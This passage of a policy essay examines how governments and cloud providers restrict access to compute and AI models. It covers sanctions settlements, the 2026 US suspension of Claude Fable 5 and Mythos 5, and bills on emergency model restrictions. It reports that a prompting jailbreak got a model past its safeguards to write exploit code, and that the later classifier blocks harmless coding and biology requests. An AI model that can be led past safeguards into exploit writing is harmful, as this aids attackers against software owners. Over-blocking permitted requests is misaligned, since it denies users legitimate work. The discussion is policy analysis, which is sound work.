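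Personal liability works differently because a manager's gain from a breach is usually far smaller than the company's. Suppose a manager would earn a $200,000 bonus from a forbidden deal. At a 5% detection rate, a penalty as bad for the manager as losing more than $4 million would deter the deal. A prison sentence or the end of a career could be that bad, and prosecuting one manager wouldn't interrupt anyone's cloud service. But it is hard to prove who knew what in a large company, where one team sells the chips, another checks the customer and a third sees the usage. Prosecutors might end up charging a junior employee who followed instructions.

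On this analysis, a regulator should start with a monitor and a fine, then suspend growth in the affected region, and widen the cap if the provider resists. It should announce these steps in advance and carry them out when needed, because a provider will judge *q* largely by what happened to others.

### The record so far

US sanctions authorities have penalised Amazon and Microsoft, but for small sums and without restricting their access to anything. In July 2020, Amazon agreed to pay $134,523 to the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Between 2011 and 2018, it had processed orders, mostly for retail goods, from people in sanctioned places such as Crimea and Iran, and from people who worked for sanctioned governments' embassies. Its screening software missed simple spelling variations, such as "Krimea". The transactions were worth about $269,000, and the maximum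 penalty was over $1 billion.

Microsoft's April 2023 settlement is closer to the problem of checking cloud customers. Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC and BIS about $3.3 million combined, before a credit from BIS. OFAC found 1,339 apparent violations from 2012 to 2019, involving $12.1 million in software and services. Most involved sanctioned Russian companies or people in Crimea. Microsoft sold much of this through resellers and often lacked complete information about the final customers. Its screening also missed some subsidiaries of sanctioned companies and names in Cyrillic or Chinese script. In one case, staff in Russia used a false name to sell to a customer that Microsoft's screening had rejected.

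Both companies had reported their violations voluntarily and improved their checks, which justified large reductions in their penalties. Still, $3.3 million was about eight minutes of Microsoft's revenue that year. The settlements show that large, experienced companies can overlook prohibited customers for years, especially those who buy through resellers, but not how regulators would treat a company that deliberately rented compute to such customers on a large scale.

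In 2025, Microsoft acted as a regulator toward a state customer. On 6 August, the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, ordered an outside review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It continued other work for the Israeli government, including cybersecurity.

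The decision shows that a provider can impose a narrow sanction on a government without reading its files. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records, including records of the unit's storage use in the Netherlands. But it acted seven weeks after journalists published the story, and an earlier review in May had found no evidence of a breach. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data and planned to transfer it to Amazon. If the unit could resume the same work there, the sanction mainly ended Microsoft's own involvement.

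A contract can prevent a provider from restricting a customer's access. In October 2025, the Guardian reported that Israel's 2021 cloud agreement with Google and Amazon forbids them to restrict the government's use of their services, even if that use breaches their ordinary terms. A gatekeeper that accepts such a clause gives up its main sanction before it knows how the customer will behave.

### Conflicting laws

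A global provider may break one country's law by obeying another's. After the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, Deutsche Telekom, whose group earned about half its revenue in the United States, ended its telephone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the bank could challenge the termination, and that Deutsche Telekom might have to prove it had another reason for it. But the court said that judges should weigh the economic losses the company would face if it kept the customer.

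The Blocking Statute covers listed American laws on Cuba and Iran, not chip controls. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law is broader. Since 2021, it has let Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them. Amazon and Microsoft offer cloud services in China through local partners. BIS could penalise either company for serving a Chinese tenant in Malaysia without a required licence, but if the company cut the tenant off to comply, the tenant could try to sue it in a Chinese court.

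Rules on data cause similar conflicts. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require an American provider to hand over data it controls even when the servers are in Europe, while EU privacy law restricts such transfers. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval. Customer checks involve another kind of sensitive information, since a provider may have to tell an American supplier who owns its European clients.

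Companies sometimes respond to conflicting laws by cutting off more customers than necessary. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The EU had imposed sanctions on Nayara days earlier, but India had not. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. It was unclear whose rules an American provider should follow when serving an Indian customer under European sanctions.

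### Foreign fears of being cut off

Cases like Nayara's make foreign customers worry that a political dispute could shut down their systems. The worry grew in Europe in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German alternative.

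European institutions responded in 2026 by moving some of their own purchases away from American providers. In January, the European Parliament called for more technological sovereignty, and France announced that government departments would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a state-developed service by 2027. In April, the European Commission awarded cloud contracts worth up to €180 million to four European bidders. One of them works with S3NS, a Thales subsidiary that uses Google's cloud technology, which shows how hard it is to stop relying on American technology entirely. Synergy estimated in 2025 that European providers held about 15% of their home market.

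American providers have tried to keep European customers by offering them protection against the US government. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026, with EU-based staff and independent access to the source code needed to keep it running. These measures could help Europeans through a sudden cut-off, but they do not remove American influence, since Amazon still owns the European company and new Nvidia chips remain subject to US export rules.

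Governments could also negotiate for guaranteed access to frontier AI, which Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests the United States could offer in return for safety and security commitments. The paper considers getting other countries to trust American assurances a major obstacle. Building an independent alternative is also difficult, because many countries would have to cooperate and Washington might offer some of them separate deals to prevent it. A country may manage with good open-weight models for many purposes and need American systems only for a few demanding tasks.

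More European capacity would affect both parts of the deterrence calculation. Hospitals and banks would have alternatives, so excluding an American provider would harm them less and *q* would rise. But the provider would have less business abroad to lose once some customers had left, so *V* would fall. Each time the United States uses a provider to punish a foreign customer, it also gives the others more reason to leave, and so loses influence over them.

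### How financial regulators supervise suppliers

Banks depend on a few cloud companies too. When a fault hit Amazon's data centres in Virginia on 20 October 2025, customers of Lloyds and Halifax in Britain had trouble using their accounts. Financial regulators can't ban Amazon after every failure, so the EU and UK have created ways to supervise important suppliers directly.

In November 2025, the European supervisory authorities named 19 technology suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. They chose these companies because of how much the financial system relies on them, not because they had broken a rule. A lead overseer can now demand documents, inspect sites and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can owe a daily penalty of up to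 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €300 billion, the maximum is about €8.2 million a day, or €1.5 billion in total.

The overseer can't order a supplier to follow its recommendations, but it can publish a refusal. National regulators can then ask banks what they are doing about the risk. As a last resort, regulators can require banks to suspend or end their use of the service, but they must first consider the effect on the banks and give them time to adjust. The Act also requires banks to have exit plans for important services, so they can move to another supplier or bring the work in-house.

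In Britain, the Treasury designates suppliers for supervision by the Bank of England and two financial regulators. The regulators can set resilience standards, commission expert reviews and, in serious cases, restrict a supplier's services to financial firms. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported on AI in finance, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and the committee urged it to act.

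Both systems aim to prevent outages and cyberattacks, so supervisors don't check whether a cloud customer is training a forbidden model. But a regulator could usefully apply the same method to frontier compute. It could designate the few providers that control most AI chips, inspect how they check their customers, and test whether they treat developers they own stakes in the same as other developers. It could do this before suspecting a breach, which is important because Microsoft's and Amazon's failures each lasted about seven years.

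Exit plans would be the most valuable part to copy. A hospital that has tested a move to another cloud can survive its provider's suspension, so the regulator can use that last resort more easily and threaten it more credibly. Large AI workloads are harder to move, because a developer may have written its software for one provider's chips and other providers may have no spare capacity. A regulator could start by requiring exit plans for essential public services, then require developers to keep a copy of their model weights and enough compatible software to restart elsewhere.

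## When a government decides who may use a model

Financial supervisors can inspect a cloud company for years before they restrict it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models three days after their release, in a letter that took effect immediately.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners.

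The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to stop all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer and left its other models running. A client alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

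More than 100 security researchers objected publicly that the shutdown was hampering defensive work, Cybersecurity News (2026) reports. Access then returned in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce barred foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
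| 26 June | Commerce approved selected organisations | No customers | About 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls | No customers | The same organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | The public | Approved organisations, with talks continuing about others |

The figure of 100 comes from press reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

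### What triggered the order

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards through prompting. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Engadget reports that other companies had also warned the government.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this mattered. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable's safeguards block as a precaution.

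Officials gave reporters a different account, according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*. They said they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". They first urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. The controls followed soon after. The risk-analysis firm RANE adds that the White House was worried about Chinese access.

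Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It doesn't show what a more skilled attacker could have obtained with the same technique. The NSA may have looked into that, but without a published assessment outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the order.

Amazon's position also complicates the case, since it invests in Anthropic, resells its models and competes with them. Anthropic confirmed that the bypass was real and worked with Amazon on the response, so nothing suggests the report was false. Still, a government that acts on a competitor's warning needs to check it independently and show that it did.

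Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused contract terms allowing the Pentagon to use them for any lawful purpose, and sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the company is challenging in court. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The government's motive is hard to establish from outside, partly because its letter explained so little.

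### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more coding and debugging requests that are harmless. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model worse after its return and that basic biology questions were also blocked.

In a letter of 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises as grounds for lifting the controls. According to Cybersecurity News, the company agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the talks were meant to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

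Anthropic's own list is more specific. The company promised officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also promised prompt notice of serious jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards), staff and compute for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. Some of these commitments continued existing work.

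The promises went well beyond the original problem, which was one bypass in one model. Anthropic also didn't regain full say over who could be a Mythos customer when the controls were lifted. It said the same day that it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners.

### A criterion the gatekeeper can't observe

The June order formally excluded only foreigners, but in practice it excluded Americans too because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. A developer usually knows a customer's payment details and approximate location, but neither proves nationality. A French engineer in Boston and her American colleague may work from the same office through the same company account. Most US driving licences don't prove nationality either, so Anthropic would have needed passports or similar documents from a very large number of people.

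Guessing which users were foreign nationals would have been risky. Suppose Anthropic had kept a million users after a quick check, and 1,000 of them turned out to be foreign nationals. If BIS counted one violation per person, the maximum civil penalty at the 2025 rate would be 1,000 × $374,474, or about $374 million. An honest mistake would not have excused the breach. Because the order took effect at once, the only safe response was to cut off access for everyone.

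The problem also affects Anthropic's business customers. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company's internal tools might automatically send foreign employees' requests to a restricted model. To comply, the company would have to find every such connection and know the nationality of everyone who uses it. It was also unclear whether the order covered permanent residents. The EAR normally treat them like citizens for this purpose, but the public descriptions of the order refer simply to foreign nationals.

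A gatekeeper that can't tell whom a rule excludes must either exclude everyone or admit some people it is supposed to exclude. To avoid this, a regulator can name the organisations that may have access, as Commerce did on 26 June, although the same problem may still arise with their foreign employees. It can base the rule on location or corporate ownership, which a provider can at least investigate. It can also give the gatekeeper time to collect the missing information, as the remote-access rule does for existing data centres.

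In this case, restricting the model's behaviour would have been narrower still. The concern was that Fable would help find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic could block that for users of every nationality. An order to switch off Fable's cybersecurity functions until the company had fixed the bypass would have left most other uses unaffected and allowed foreign employees to work on the fix. If officials believed the bypass made this kind of restriction unreliable, they could have explained why only a full suspension would work.

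### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that created a gentler process. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

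The order envisages a voluntary framework for covered models. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* suggests that officials shortened the period as a compromise with those who feared slowing the industry.

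The 30 days come before the partners' access, not necessarily before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long a model can be restricted to that group. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that a developer and the government could agree never to release a model more widely. The order tells agencies to help smaller defenders obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

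Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, so a developer could decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps in coverage, and that government systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract hackers.

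The framework was due by 1 August, so it played no part in the decision on Fable. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Fable's safeguards could contain its model's ability to find vulnerabilities. Even a finished benchmark might not have resolved that dispute, because it is meant to measure what a model can do, and nobody disputed that the model behind Fable and Mythos was exceptionally good at finding them.

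Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. The scale could give regulators a clearer trigger, but someone other than the developer would have to do the scoring.

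### Who chose the customers in July?

OpenAI's next release suggested that developers no longer saw the process as optional. OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it introduced the model as a limited preview for a small group of partners and said officials had asked for the change. It had told the government which partners were taking part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes these statements and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

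*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report of 17 July that the administration was dictating which companies and other organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter. The partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak reportedly needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

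That reply doesn't fully contradict the report, because a developer could join voluntarily and then have to accept the government's choice of partners. The executive order describes the government and the developer choosing partners together. The main question is whether a developer could reject the government's list and still release its model without punishment, and two anonymous sources aren't enough to settle it.

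The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unpublished on 13 October and lists unanswered questions about which models it covers, who has access to the framework, and whether developers may share models with foreign governments. By 2 December, Anthropic's published terms mentioned government review only for the highest of its three cyber tiers. That is some evidence that the government's role is limited, though the terms may not describe every arrangement between the two.

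### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now in effect runs a licensing system. It sets the standard, helps decide who gets early access and influences the release date. Developers also know what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. But he objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits, which could let a president favour political allies or companies in which his family has invested.

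The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of American politics. It objects that the government can act without publishing a threshold, giving reasons or allowing an appeal, and could use that power against a company whose model it considers "woke". It also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, warned that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Michael, who is also a Pentagon official, had publicly attacked Anthropic before the June order.

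Defenders can point to the executive order's plain wording and to existing practice. CSIS notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. It saw the order mainly as an extension of that testing to more agencies and expected little practical change, but its assessment did not cover the export controls that followed. A government that finds a danger when testing a model can also reasonably ask the developer to delay its release, and the developer may agree because it takes the danger seriously.

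Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that the review isn't mandatory enough, because a voluntary system can't control a reckless developer or one that changes its mind. It calls cybersecurity a good place to start because an examiner can check whether a model exploits a vulnerability, whereas tests for many other dangers are less settled.

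Whether a request is voluntary in practice depends partly on what a developer expects if it refuses. GPT-5.6 waited 12 days between its preview and the reported approval, while Fable was unavailable for 19. Suppose a refusal leads to a 19-day suspension with probability *q*, and a day of suspension costs *k* times as much as a day of delay. A developer concerned only with money will agree to wait if:

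*q* > 12 / (19 × *k*)

If a day of delay before release costs a developer as much as a day of suspension, the developer will wait when it thinks a suspension is at least 63% likely. If a day of suspension costs twice as much, because customers have already built products on the model, 32% is enough. So after suspending one model, the government can influence later releases with a polite request and doesn't need to threaten every developer.

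Most model releases still don't need a licence in the sense used for chip exports, because no law requires permission. The restriction on Fable and Mythos was mandatory while it lasted, and it gave developers reason to take the later requests seriously. "De facto licensing" fairly describes this arrangement if a developer can't safely refuse such a request. The GPT-5.6 case suggests that developers can't, but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI agreed and nobody saw what would have happened if it had refused.

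### Legal authority

The executive order gives the government no new power to block a release. It cites no specific statute on AI models, and the Chokepoint State essay argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system without such a statute. The June directive relied instead on export controls, which do carry penalties.

Those powers are hard to apply to an API. Under the EAR, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Fable's users received answers, while the weights stayed on servers. BIS also said in its old advice on cloud computing that providing computational capacity was not an export. BIS could argue that some answers, such as attack code, are controlled technology. That would support a ban on those answers more easily than a ban on using Fable for tasks such as editing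 a letter.

In November 2026, BIS removed the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Developers therefore have no standing category they can use to determine in advance when their weights need a licence. The removal doesn't necessarily prevent another directive, because goods and technology without a specific classification can still fall under the EAR, and BIS can impose licence requirements by letter. The Remote Access Security Act might strengthen BIS's position if courts accepted that using a model through an API is remote access to a controlled item.

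No court ruled on the June directive, and Anthropic complied while publicly objecting. A company could still argue in court that BIS exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution, so the Cato Institute goes too far in claiming that a company has no way to reach the courts if the government doesn't publish its reasons. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing other people's speech. To rely on that ruling, a developer would have to prove coercion and persuade a court that the model's answers, or its own decision to release the model, deserve similar protection. Litigation would be slow, and a suspended model may be out of date before the case ends.

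### What Congress could put in its place

The main alternative in the House is the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July after drafting it with Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to a summary from Trahan's office (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination.

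Anthropic's draft bill would give the decision to a court. The table compares the two proposals with the June directive. Its entries for the House bill's time limits and court procedure come from PolicyRisk's summary.

| | June 2026 directive | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A security concern the letter did not detail | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
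| Decision-maker | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | A court |
| Showing required | None made public | Written finding, or a preliminary determination for a provisional order | Evidence that persuades a judge |
| Duration and review | Until Commerce withdrew it; no appeal process announced | About 45 days, then up to 90, renewable; fast court proceedings | A judge rules before the restriction applies |

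A company that wilfully violated an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could face a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and individuals could face up to ten years in prison. Civil penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day. These penalties make quick judicial review important, because a developer could hardly ignore an order while waiting for a court to rule on its legality.

The bill would improve on the June directive by requiring a written finding. But under a provisional order, a company could lose a model for 45 days, more than twice as long as the whole Fable suspension, and get it back before the government had to make its final case. Even the appeal procedure for temporary export-denial orders, which allows 15 working days for a decision, would have ended after Fable returned. If competitors may overtake a model within months, the right to appeal is worth little unless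 the appeal must be decided within days.

Getting a judge's approval first can be quick. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. These orders normally expire within 14 days unless the court extends them. A similar procedure could let the government stop an urgent danger while requiring it to present evidence early. A judge can examine classified material in private, and a lawyer with a security clearance could respond for the developer.

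Anthropic's numerical thresholds would also narrow the government's discretion. The vulnerabilities Anthropic described in June would almost certainly not meet them, although secret evidence might change that. The company has an obvious interest in a high threshold. A minimum of fifty deaths is hard to accept if officials have good evidence that a model will help kill ten people, but officials could still prosecute the people planning the attack or ask the developer to close the planners' accounts.

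The word "imminent" and a damage figure don't specify how certain the decision-maker must be. Suppose suspending a model costs $500 million and the feared attack would cause $1 billion in damage. Under the same cost comparison used for suspending a customer, suspension is justified if the chance of preventing such an attack is above one in three. If the attack would cause $10 billion in damage, a chance of about 5% is enough. A statute could require more evidence for smaller harms, or set one standard and let a judge choose a narrower restriction when the evidence is weak.

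Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, backed by Representative Ted Lieu, which would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. The bill would also require companies to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down. Waiting for an incident makes the evidence clearer, but the shutdown may come too late for the first victims.

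Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, with a companion bill in the House. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress had set up a safety agency. Congress would make the main decision itself, and disputes would be about how superintelligence is defined. One criterion is the ability to accelerate AI research, which developers say their current models already have. If that criterion were enough on its own, the ban could cover models that people use every day. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act is milder, with a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

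None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two committees on 23 July, the day Obernolte introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September he hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the floor in December. By 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't accepted her changes. These included stronger incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

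Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control the House and the Senate, but Trump can veto what they pass, and he would have a reason to veto a bill that limits his power over AI models.
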